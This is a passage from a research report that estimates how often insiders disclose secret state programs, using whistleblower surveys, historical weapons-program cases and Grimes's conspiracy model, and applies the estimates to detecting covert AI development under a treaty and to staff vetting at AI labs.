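The examples that soldiers give also don't resemble the work of an AI program. Shooting a prisoner is obviously wrong and has an obvious victim, but writing training code for a prohibited model could look like ordinary engineering. An officer might also believe superiors who told him that the treaty allowed the work or that the other side was already cheating.

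### Federal employees who see wrongdoing

The best large survey of how US federal employees respond to wrongdoing they see is in the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). The board, which hears appeals from federal employees, sent its 2010 questionnaire to 71,970 civilian staff, including those of the Defense Department, and 58 percent replied. Of those who replied, 11.1 percent said they had personally observed, or obtained direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activities involving their agency in the last 12 months, down from 17.7 percent in 1992.

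The board then asked whom they had told. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Person or body told | Share of those who had seen wrongdoing, 2010 |
|---|---|
| Did not report it | 35.0% |
| Co-worker | 35.9% |
| Immediate supervisor | 33.4% |
| Family member or friend | 20.5% |
| Higher-level supervisor | 19.9% |
| Agency inspector general | 5.1% |
| Member of Congress or congressional staff | 1.8% |
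| News media | 0.6% |
| Advocacy group outside government | 0.6% |

Telling a supervisor or the agency's own inspector general is not disclosure to an outsider. If nobody chose more than one of the last three answers, 3.0 percent of those who had seen wrongdoing took it to Congress, the media or an advocacy group, or about one in 300 of all respondents. The 0.6 percent who went to the media were roughly 28 people, so that estimate is imprecise.

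Three percent in a year would be 30 disclosures per 1,000 people who knew of the wrongdoing, far more than the illustrative rate of one per 1,000 used earlier. But the most common problem was waste from a badly managed program, at 38.9 percent. Employees who complain to a congressman about waste do not normally risk prison, as they might if they revealed a secret program. The survey excluded the CIA and had no separate questions about classified work.

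The table includes family members and friends, who have no role in stopping wrongdoing, and the board counts telling them as venting. In a secret program, though, an insider who confides in his brother has told an outsider who has not been vetted and has no clearance or pension to lose.

Silence has become less common since the board's earlier surveys, at least on these measures. GAO cites the board's finding that 69 percent of employees who knew of misconduct in 1983 did not report it, and 53 percent said their main reason was that they expected nothing to be done. In 1992, about 40 percent did not report misconduct they knew of.

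The seriousness of the wrongdoing seems to matter more than rewards. In the 2010 survey, 97 percent said a danger to people's lives would be important in deciding whether to report, compared with 16 percent who said the same of a cash award. The most common worry was a lack of proof, which 74 percent said would affect their decision to at least some extent. An insider who believed that a covert AI program threatened lives would have the strongest of these motives but might find the danger hard to prove.

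In a survey at a large military base, *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (2004) found that employees were significantly more likely to report mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations than safety problems, stealing, waste or discrimination. The main reason for staying silent was again a belief that nothing could be done. People may therefore say that danger matters most and still report it less often than other problems.

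Reporting wrongdoing was risky, mainly for people who lost their anonymity. In the 2010 survey, 42.5 percent of the federal employees who had reported wrongdoing said others had identified them as the source. About 36 percent of those identified said they had experienced reprisal or a threat of it in the last year. Among roughly 400 employees who perceived reprisals, about half cited a poor performance appraisal and 39 percent a denied promotion. If their perceptions were right, complaining can hurt a person's chances of promotion in civilian agencies too.

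### What soldiers say they would report

Soldiers in Iraq were often unwilling to report members of their own unit, even within the army. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives results from two army surveys. In 2006, 36 percent of 1,320 soldiers agreed that they would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant, and 44 percent for injuring or killing an innocent one. In 2007, the figures among 2,195 soldiers were 34 and 41 percent. The Associated Press reported a higher army figure for the 2006 question about killing or wounding, with a little more than half of Army soldiers and less than half of Marines saying they would report it. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but in both accounts a very large share of soldiers did not say they would report a killing.

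These attitudes can change quickly. Between December 2007 and January 2008, officers of one brigade led 60- to 90-minute discussions of film scenes involving looting, the killing of civilians and the reporting of violations. Before the training, 36.0 percent of 397 soldiers said they would report a colleague for mistreating a non-combatant. About three months after it, 58.9 percent of 421 soldiers said so. The researchers surveyed different soldiers each time and had no untrained comparison group, so other changes during the deployment may explain part of the rise. Soldiers may also have learned what answer their commanders wanted.

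If the training did work, commanders have considerable influence over whether their staff speak up. In Iraq they used that influence to encourage reporting, but the leaders of a covert AI program could use the same close groups and respected officers to teach that secrecy protects the nation. The Psychologist, summarising work by Miceli and colleagues, describes the chilling effect when co-workers dismiss a person's concern. A small team that believes in its mission could produce that effect without any order from its leaders.

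None of these surveys asked soldiers whether they would go to a journalist or a foreign government. The war-college questionnaire came closest, with an option to release sensitive but unclassified information to the press, but Just Security's article does not report how many officers chose it.

### Chang Hsien-yi and Taiwan's nuclear program

Long service and high rank did not prevent the exposure of Taiwan's nuclear weapons work. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi was deputy director of the nuclear energy research centre at the military-run Chungshan Institute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). He was also a CIA informant. The details of his vetting are not well known, but he had spent his career in the military's research system and had passed whatever checks a colonel needed to help run the site. Compartmentation could not keep the project's purpose from him because he was one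 of its leading engineers.

In January 1988 the CIA brought him out of Taiwan. His wife and children had already left for Japan, apparently on holiday, so they were beyond the state's reach. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, American officials thought his information was specific enough for Taiwanese intelligence to identify him as its source.

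Chang's information had a large effect. Taiwan had broken its commitments to Washington by building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium, and it stopped construction under American pressure, the Los Angeles Times reported that March. A verifier under an AI treaty would hope for an insider who could similarly provide specific knowledge of a forbidden facility early enough to stop it.

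Chang told reporters that he feared "politically ambitious" people would use the weapons and harm Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times (2017). He argued that he had followed President Chiang Ching-kuo's policy of keeping the ability to make nuclear weapons without making them, and that at most he had betrayed the defence minister. A critic replied that Chang, a colonel, had betrayed his nation and left it without a deterrent. Chang gave this account decades later, when he had good reason to present himself well, but Cheung, who interviewed him for CNN, found that he still thought he had made the right choice.

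The Taipei Times reports that the military listed him as a fugitive because he was an officer, and that the warrant for his arrest lasted until July 2000. He spent those years in the United States, where the military could not arrest him. By the definitions used here he was a spy, and if his stated motive is true he was also a whistleblower.

### Joseph Darby and Abu Ghraib

Specialist Joseph Darby, a junior enlisted reservist, served with a military police company at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. He learned of the abuse of prisoners there because a fellow soldier, Charles Graner, gave him discs of photographs. Security vetting had little to do with his access, since the photographs were a colleague's snapshots, not a classified file. In January 2004 Darby passed them to the army's criminal investigators, at first without admitting he was the source. He later testified that the abuse went against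 his own beliefs and what he had learned about the rules of war.

Darby reported inside the army, so his case does not count as disclosure to an outsider, though it is often told as a story of exposure. It does show that military training can give soldiers a reason to act against comrades. After Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld named him at a televised congressional hearing that May, Darby and his wife faced so much hostility back home that they had to move.

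The public learned of the abuse when CBS broadcast photographs in April 2004. The uncle of one of the accused soldiers had contacted the network because he wanted to show that his nephew was taking the blame for a wider failure. The internal investigation had given more people a reason to talk, including a relative over whom the army had no authority. If a covert AI program punished an employee, his family might likewise disclose it.

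### Chelsea Manning and WikiLeaks

Chelsea Manning joined the army in 2007, partly to pay for college, and became an intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance. She was a specialist, a junior enlisted rank, when she copied files at a base near Baghdad. Her superiors had seen her emotional outbursts before the unit left for Iraq and had discussed leaving her behind, but the army was short of analysts and she kept her access.

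The networks she used held far more than she needed, including diplomatic cables from all over the world. In early 2010, after failing to interest two American newspapers, she sent material to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. She confided in an online acquaintance, who reported her, and she was in custody by the end of May. She told her court-martial that she wanted to start a public debate about the wars and American foreign policy. The court sentenced her to 35 years, but she served about seven because President Obama shortened the sentence.

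Military law and the habits of service did not stop Manning, and a pension nearly two decades away is unlikely to have influenced her much. Better supervision might have stopped her. Her case is weaker evidence about a covert AI program, because a careful state would not give a junior analyst access to hundreds of thousands of files outside her job. However, it might have to give a junior engineer a fairly clear view of the one project he worked on.

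### A missing comparison

The cases of Chang and Manning show that military selection lets through people who will disclose, at both senior and junior ranks. They don't show how many others had similar knowledge and kept quiet. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because a colonel who passes secrets to a foreign government may never be publicly identified if his handlers protect him.

No published study appears to compare disclosure by military and civilian staff with equal access to the same secrets. The surveys of federal employees and soldiers used different questions about different wrongs, so their answers cannot be used to make this comparison. A proper study would follow officers and civilian contractors on the same projects, with the same clearances and similar knowledge, and count only disclosures to outsiders.

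A study comparing disclosure rates between soldiers and civilians would need a great many people. Suppose that civilians disclose at a rate of one per 1,000 person-years and soldiers at half that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 47,000 person-years in each group, or 4,700 people followed for ten years. They would then expect about 47 disclosures by civilians and 24 by soldiers. Only a government could assemble such records, and they would still omit undetected disclosures.

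## How often have insiders exposed secret state programs?

No government has published the records needed to calculate a disclosure rate directly. Researchers instead start from programs that later became public, count the insiders who spoke and estimate how many others knew. The number of disclosures is usually one or zero, and the number of people who knew is often a guess that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The resulting rates are so small that they are easiest to express per million person-years. The illustrative rate used earlier, one disclosure per 1,000 person-years, equals 1,000 per million person-years.

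### Grimes's estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, an attempt to test conspiracy theories by asking how long a large group could hide a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer. The model assumes that most participants want to keep the secret, that they act independently, and that a single leak exposes everything. It includes accidental leaks, so it covers slightly more than deliberate disclosure.

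If N people know the secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Grimes treats φ as the expected number of failures per year. The chance of exposure within t years is then

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

When N × p is small, φ is almost equal to it, and the model reduces to the earlier relation between knowing insiders, years and disclosure rate. For very large groups the model gives odd results, because φ can never exceed one failure a year. Grimes finds that a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would take 3.68 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. Using N × p as the rate would give about 1.8 years. A covert AI program would be far too small for this limit to matter.

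To estimate p, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each one came out, which gives a minimum value:

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

Edward Snowden exposed the first, PRISM, an NSA program that collected internet communications. The second was the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service left African-American men with syphilis untreated long after penicillin was available. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, exposed it in 1972. The third was unreliable forensic work at the FBI, which Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI laboratory, made public in 1998. The last column of the table divides one disclosure by the person-years, without Grimes's 50 percent assumption.

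| Case | People | Years | Person-years | Grimes's p, per million | Simple rate, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 | 4.09 | 5.6 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 167,500 | 4.20 | 6.0 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 245 | 333 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about four exposures per million people per year, to favor the conspirators. At that rate, a secret shared by about 2,500 people would have a 5 percent chance of exposure within five years, and one shared by about 1,250 would have the same chance within ten.

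For a program with 200 knowing insiders that runs for five years, the lowest value gives a 0.4 percent chance of exposure, and the FBI value gives about 22 percent. Grimes could reasonably ignore the higher figure because his conclusion held without it. A verifier needs to consider it because, of the three cases, the FBI case is the closest in size to a covert AI program.

### The published correction

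Grimes also considered secrets whose participants gradually die or disappear. He put the shrinking number of people into a formula that is valid only for a constant number, and his graphs showed the chance of exposure rising to a peak and then falling. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that the fall is impossible. The graphs show the chance that exposure has happened by a given date, which cannot fall because an exposed secret stays exposed.

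Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

The correction changed his result for a one-off event whose participants are 40 years old on average and die at normal rates. He originally found that about 650 participants would be enough to push the chance of exposure above 5 percent. The corrected figure is about 1,328 over ten years. The correction did not change the results for groups of constant size or the three estimates of p. The corrected formula also suits real programs better because their staff numbers rise and fall, but N should include former employees who still know the secret.

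Critics doubted that much of the paper still held. In the discussion that nmrqip started, the paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, defended the estimates of p, arguing that three were better than none. The economist Richard Tol replied that three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called the remaining model a standard probability curve with improbable assumptions. He accepted that a very large group would struggle to keep a secret, but thought people already knew this.

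### Objections to the four-per-million figure

Grimes's equations were easier to repair than his data, which could include only secrets that had come out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging all toupees by the bad ones, since nobody notices the good ones. If ten programs each accumulate 10,000 person-years and insiders expose two of them, the true rate is 20 exposures per million person-years. A researcher who knows only about the two exposed programs would calculate 100.

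Grimes acknowledged that this bias could make his estimate of p too high, but he thought his generous headcounts probably outweighed it, because he had counted whole institutions instead of only the people who knew. For PRISM, he used the entire NSA staff. Robbins suggests that only hundreds of people, or even tens, might have been involved. If 300 people knew, the same calculation gives a p of 409 per million, a hundred times the published figure.

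The other two headcounts are no better. The figure of 6,700 for Tuskegee is the size of the Public Health Service's entire modern officer corps, although a much smaller division ran the study. At the FBI, 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal, but Grimes counted 500 forensic staff because Whitehurst had exposed wider problems.

Counting only the participants would also be wrong. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, discusses the philosopher M Dentith's observation that the three men who exposed these scandals had not taken part in the wrongdoing but had discovered it while working in the same institutions. The count should therefore include everyone in a position to discover the secret, a number Hagen considers hopelessly vague and perhaps impossible to measure. He also notes that medical journals had published results from Tuskegee for years. Of the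 three cases, only PRISM closely resembles a secret state program.

Hagen's most useful objection for a verifier is to the assumption that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that his employer was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information before Snowden. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he had proof. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, and a group of African-American professionals sent *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* an editorial about it that had no effect.

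Grimes therefore measured successful exposures, which are rarer than disclosures. If three earlier insiders had told outsiders about the same surveillance, the disclosure rate would be four times the exposure rate. The difference matters under a treaty, because a verifier with inspectors and satellites might be able to act on a report that a newspaper would ignore.

The general form of Grimes's model still holds despite these objections, as the risk of exposure grows with time and with the number of people who know. However, his figure of four per million is not a sound estimate for knowing insiders. It is not a reliable minimum either, since nobody knows how many secrets are missing from the sample. A better estimate requires programs with at least some evidence of who knew what.

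### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons program is probably the closest historical parallel to a covert AI program. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in April 1972 and secretly expanded its weapons work at about the same time. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and production plants under civilian cover, plus five military sites.

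Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the program had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Staff heard different cover stories depending on how much they needed to know. Some were told only that their institute did civilian research, and others that it was developing defences against biological attack. Officially, only people with a permit called F clearance knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 employees had F clearance.

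Many more must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the program, later remarked that only someone very inexperienced could have failed to understand what the work was for. But a scientist could know that he was making weapons without knowing that a treaty forbade them. Biopreparat scientists have claimed that nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda* reported that it had taken effect but did not print its main prohibitions.

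The KGB also gave staff a reason to accept the work. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB claimed that the United States was doing the same. Some found these briefings crude. A state running a covert AI program could easily make a similar claim about a rival, and its staff would have no safe way to check it.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a visit to France in 1989. Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but most accounts say October. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed that the program was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. His disclosure was unusually valuable because he was senior enough to describe the network as well as his own laboratory.

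Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in the autumn of 1992. He confirmed and extended Pasechnik's account, but by then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and President Boris Yeltsin had ordered an end to the offensive program that April. Alibek's defection is therefore poor evidence about disclosure while the Soviet state was fully in control.

Alibek says in *Biohazard* that nearly every important government institution played a role in the Soviet biological weapons program, including the agriculture and health ministries and the Academy of Sciences. A count of laboratory staff would therefore miss some of the people who knew about it. Alibek has also said that in 1990 he brought the Foreign Ministry a written denial of British and American charges, and that Viktor Karpov, the deputy minister who received it, told him he knew none of the denial was true.

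Estimates of the program's size vary widely. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of more than 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 were experts on deadly pathogens. The obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001) says Biopreparat employed several thousand scientists and technicians. The table uses the larger estimate and counts one disclosure in the 17 years from 1972 to 1989. The number of people with F clearance extrapolates Vector's proportion to all 40,000 workers.

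| Group | People | Person-years | Disclosures per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 40,000 | 680,000 | 1.5 |
| Scientists | 9,000 | 153,000 | 6.5 |
| Pathogen experts | 1,000–2,000 | 17,000–34,000 | 29–59 |
| People with F clearance | about 290 | about 4,900 | about 206 |

The rate for people with F clearance is about 140 times the rate for all workers, although both rates are based on the same defection. If many pathogen experts understood what they were doing, the rate among knowing insiders was probably between 29 and 206 per million. The calculation assumes the program had its full staff from the start. If average staffing was half that, every rate doubles.

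The rates are also uncertain because a single event could easily be due to chance. The conventional 95 percent interval for one event runs from about one fortieth of the estimate to 5.6 times it, or about 5 to 1,150 per million for people with F clearance. Ending the count at Pasechnik's defection also raises the rates a little, because the period stops at the event itself. Extending it to the end of 1991 would lower every figure by about a tenth.

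Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, may have disclosed the program before Pasechnik did. He later wrote that when Moscow accepted the treaty, the military had no intention of giving up biological weapons. He had worked closely with the foreign minister but not in the program. Counting him would double the number of insiders who disclosed, but the count of all insiders would then have to include an unknown number of diplomats and officials.

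Zilinskas finds that none of the officers and officials who operated the program's military side has spoken publicly, except to deny that it existed or had an offensive purpose. The numbers are too small to show whether military staff were more reliable. The Federation of American Scientists puts the staff of the Defense Ministry's laboratories at about 10,000, which amounts to 170,000 person-years over the same period. If they had made disclosures at the rate for all workers, the expected number would be 0.25, and the chance of none would be 78 percent.

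### South Africa, Iraq and Israel

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993. No insider is publicly known to have exposed the weapons before then, although foreign governments had long been suspicious. A Soviet satellite had spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977.

The physicist David Albright reported in 1994 that the main weapons site opened in 1981 with about 100 employees, of whom about 40 worked directly on the weapons. When the government ended the program in 1989, the site had 300 employees, about half of them in weapons work. If the weapons staff grew steadily from 40 to 150 over those eight years, they worked a total of about 760 person-years.

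If no disclosures are found in n person-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For South Africa, with none found in 760 person-years, that limit is about 3,900 per million person-years, nearly four times the illustrative rate. A small program can easily stay secret even if its staff are fairly likely to talk.

The silence of Iraqi insiders is more informative because their program was much larger. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, in breach of its treaty commitments. David Kay, who led nuclear inspections there in 1991, later put the number of scientists at about 7,000. If the number grew steadily from almost nothing in 1982, they had worked a total of about 31,500 person-years by the end of the Gulf War in early 1991. Western governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but overlooked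 its main enrichment method, which used large electromagnets.

A few months after Iraq's defeat, an Iraqi engineer reached American forces and described this work, and inspectors soon found the equipment. Counting him gives a rate of about 32 per million. Without him, the upper limit is about 95 per million for the years before the defeat. Iraq was a particularly dangerous place to object. Hussain al-Shahristani, a senior nuclear scientist who refused to work on weapons, spent more than a decade in prison. The low rate may be due more to fear than to careful recruitment.

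In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu told *The Sunday Times* about Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona, adding another disclosure to the count. The newspaper reported that only about 150 of the centre's 2,700 employees could enter the underground building where Israel extracted plutonium. If about 150 people had access throughout the 20 years before his disclosure, the group had accumulated about 3,000 person-years.

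| Program and group | Period | Person-years | Known disclosures | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, people with F clearance | 1972–1989 | 4,900 | 1 | 206 |
| Israel, plutonium staff | 1966–1986 | 3,000 | 1 | 333 |
| South Africa, weapons staff | 1981–1989 | 760 | 0 | 0 (limit about 3,900) |
| Iraq, nuclear scientists | 1982–early 1991 | 31,500 | 0 | 0 (limit about 95) |

Together the four programs had two known disclosures in about 40,000 person-years, or 50 per million. Iraq accounts for most of the person-years, and without it the rate is about 230 per million. A program with 1,000 person-years would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one disclosure at the lower rate and about a 21 percent chance at the higher one. Both chances are well below the 63 percent at the illustrative rate.

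These rates suit a covert AI program better than Grimes's four per million because their denominators are estimates of how many people knew. They are still rough, because the four programs are not a random sample and every denominator depends on an assumption about staffing. All the states involved had selected and frightened their staff, so the rates already include much of the effect of vetting and deterrence, and it would be wrong to reduce them again by the full effect.

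### Disclosures that never become public

A count of known disclosures misses those that the recipient keeps secret. Intelligence agencies have good reason to keep them secret, since publicity could endanger an informant or end his access. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, for example, was a CIA informant inside Taiwan's nuclear program, and his departure revealed his role. If he had stayed and retired quietly, the public might never have heard of him.

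Pasechnik's disclosure also stayed out of public view at first. In May 1990 the British and American governments privately confronted Soviet officials with what they had learned and said they wanted to settle the matter without public discussion. If the Soviet Union had survived and quietly closed the program, a researcher today might record no disclosure.

South Africa's record could have similar gaps. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, spied for the Soviet Union for about 20 years until his arrest in 1983. He later spoke about secret nuclear and missile dealings between South Africa and Israel. He was not on the weapons staff, and it is unclear how much he told Moscow about nuclear matters, but his case shows that a government could receive such information for years without the public knowing.

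The American atomic bomb project shows how much a calculated disclosure rate can change as more spies become publicly known. At least four people at the Los Alamos laboratory passed information to the Soviet Union during the war. The public learned about Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass in 1950, Theodore Hall in the 1990s and Oscar Seborer in 2019. If an average of 3,000 people worked there for two and a half years, or 7,500 person-years, a researcher would have calculated a rate of zero in 1949, 267 spies per million person-years at the end of 1950 and 533 in 2020.

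Los Alamos differed from a forbidden program in important ways. The United States was at war, the Soviet Union was its ally, and some of the spies sympathised with communism. But the case suggests that well-guarded programs can have disclosure rates of several hundred per million while appearing secure to the public.

Hidden disclosures make the observed rate too low, but programs that remain secret tend to make it too high. Suppose that known programs account for a fifth of all person-years in secret programs, and that a third of disclosures become public. If all the public disclosures came from known programs, the true rate would be 60 percent of the observed one. Nobody knows either fraction, so the observed rate could be too high or too low.

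A disclosure can help a verifier without becoming public, but only if the verifier hears about it. A national intelligence agency that receives information from an insider may withhold it to protect him or to gain an advantage over a rival. Insiders could therefore speak to outsiders much more often than useful reports reach the verifier.

### American leak referrals

Counts of classified leaks in the United States are larger, but they measure something other than the exposure of secret programs. When classified information appears in the press, the agency responsible for the information can refer the matter to the Justice Department as a possible crime. The department received 120 referrals in 2017, 88 in 2018, 71 in 2019 and 55 in 2020, according to figures released under the Freedom of Information Act. The average was 83.5 a year, or roughly 20 per million people eligible for access to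 classified information, based on the eligible population of about 4.24 million in October 2019.

The result is close to some of the program rates, but this means little. A referral starts with a news story, which might concern a diplomatic conversation, a military plan or an intelligence assessment. The program or agency involved is often already public. A senior official may have leaked the information to promote a policy, without believing anyone had done wrong. One leaker can cause several referrals, and several people can contribute to one story.

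A referral does not mean that anyone has identified a source. From 2005 to 2009, agencies sent the Justice Department 183 referrals, from which the FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects. Agencies also decide which leaks to refer, and they may not refer a story if an investigation would confirm that it was accurate. A rise in referrals can therefore just as easily result from a stricter administration as from employees leaking more.

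Passing documents directly to a foreign service would not normally lead to such a referral, because nothing appears in the press. The denominator is just as unsuitable, because most of the 4.24 million people do not know of any secret and unlawful program. The rate of 20 per million mainly shows that there are dozens of official complaints about leaks each year, even in a country with a free press and millions of people with security clearances.

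### What a sample of whistleblowers can show

Research on whistleblowers reveals more about their motives than their numbers. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Ethan Beri drew a random sample from Wikipedia's and the Government Accountability Project's lists of notable whistleblowers. He used press reports, interviews and academic work to fill in 58 fields for each case. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, and 73 percent took place in the United States.

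At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers appeared to have some moral motive. Motives were often mixed. Money played a part in 27 percent of cases and a grudge in at least 33 percent. Whistleblowers have reason to describe themselves as principled, so Beri compared accounts from different people and considered what each had to gain, which reduces this bias but cannot remove it. Famous whistleblowers may also be more principled than obscure ones, since journalists and advocacy groups tend to celebrate people with admirable motives.

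Between 57 and 67 percent of the sample suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases with unclear evidence. Harassment was the most common form, affecting 27 to 37 percent, and employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 percent. At least 13 percent received death threats. Most people in the sample were publicly named, and only 13 percent had sought anonymity. Informants who stay anonymous may avoid retaliation, but they are also unlikely to appear on such a list.

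Government bodies were responsible for the wrongdoing in 13 of the 30 cases (43 percent), but the insiders in those cases may not all have been state employees, because some people at government agencies work for contractors. The intelligence sector accounted for 20 percent of cases, including three involving the NSA. Intelligence staff may be unusually willing to speak, or their disclosures may be unusually famous.

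These percentages cannot be turned into a disclosure rate, because everyone in the sample spoke and the dataset does not count colleagues who knew the same facts and stayed silent. Beri deliberately chose people from lists of those who had disclosed successfully. The finding on moral motives also cannot show that principled people are more likely to disclose, because most of the silent colleagues might have been principled too.

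The timing of the reports is more useful for estimating risk over a program's life. At least 67 percent of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of all first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent of the whistleblowers had reported outside it by their final report. If insiders in secret programs behave similarly, the risk of disclosure may be highest soon after a person learns what the program is for, and an internal complaint may be the last warning its managers get. A constant annual rate would then understate the risk from new recruits and overstate the risk from people who have known for years and said nothing.

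## How often do employees of commercial AI labs disclose, and how are they vetted?

The historical disclosure rates come from states that chose their staff carefully and could imprison them for talking. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind go through lighter checks and mostly risk losing their jobs and money. They criticise their employers in public fairly often, but very few have revealed anything like a hidden program, so any estimate of their disclosure rate depends heavily on what counts as disclosure.

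### Hiring and security checks

Labs publish more about how they protect their models than about how they choose their staff. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for a new model, including a rule that two people must authorise access to its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had restricted some projects to approved staff, who could discuss them in shared offices only with colleagues on the same project. Such rules limit what employees can learn or take, but they don't affect whom the lab hires.

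*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, describes what stricter checks would involve. It sets out five security levels for protecting the techniques behind AI progress. The levels are benchmarks based on expert opinion, not a survey of what labs do. The table lists the main measures aimed at staff for every level except the first, which adds only technical measures.

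| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures aimed at staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional opportunists | Security training, exit procedures, whistleblower reporting and protection |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled insiders | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Limits on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, review of publications and social media |
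| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many frontier developers may already meet the first two levels, and that a company could reach the third and still look like a company. The fourth and fifth would change how a lab works and might require government help. A lab at level 4 would also set "canary traps", false details planted to identify leakers. The table lists whistleblower protection as a security measure, presumably because an employee who trusts an internal channel has less reason to call a journalist.

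The experts RAND consulted worried most about people as a route to a lab's secrets, and rated former employees as a feasible route even for the least capable attackers. One researcher can explain a valuable technique to another in a short conversation.

*America's Superintelligence Project* gives a harsher account. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and intelligence professionals. They describe a "deeply rooted culture of bad personnel security", in which researchers recommend and hire people from their own social circles with little thought for national security. They call leaks "extremely common" and say that they received updates on confidential training runs as early as 2020, as independent researchers. Most of their sources are anonymous, and they were making recommendations for a secure national superintelligence project, which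 gives them a reason to stress the labs' weaknesses. They also found that most American labs had improved somewhat since their previous investigation, and the labs may have improved further since April 2025.

One former researcher said that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the US government. If that is right, some labs were already using their security efforts to prevent disclosure as well as theft.

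### What a private employer may ask

American law limits how closely a lab could copy the government's security clearance process. The 1988 ban on most polygraph use by private employers applies to labs, though it lets the federal government test the staff of some defence and intelligence contractors. A lab must get a candidate's written consent before buying a background report from an outside company. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally bars employers from asking about criminal convictions before making a conditional offer. The state also forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, so a formal loyalty check on someone's views about AI regulation would be legally risky.

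Nationality is the most difficult issue in vetting lab employees. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier lab researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high portion of employees were Chinese nationals. A government adjudicator would treat many of these employees' family ties as a concern, but a private employer that rejected them for the same reason could break laws against discrimination by national origin or citizenship, unless a law or government contract required the restriction. Harris and Harris propose an executive order that would let labs hire and dismiss people based on government background checks, partly to protect the labs from wrongful-dismissal lawsuits.

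These limits apply more to formal checks than to informal ones. A manager can read a candidate's posts about AI risk or ask a former colleague what the candidate is like, and a rejected candidate would struggle to prove that either affected the decision.

Some lab employees already hold security clearances. OpenAI said in February 2026 that cleared staff would be involved in its classified work for the Pentagon. The number of cleared staff involved is not public. They could go to prison for revealing the Pentagon's secrets, but would more likely face dismissal or a lawsuit for revealing OpenAI's.

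### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

In China, the line between commercial and state-controlled staff is much less clear. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. The authorities have long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. They select private AI staff based on their perceived importance to the country, rather than on seniority or employer alone. The report relies on anonymous sources, who did not know how many people the rule covers.

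By September 2026 the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they cover people whom officials consider a danger to "industrial or technological security". The authorities can also bar people who engage in illegal activities abroad from leaving China for six months to three years after they return.

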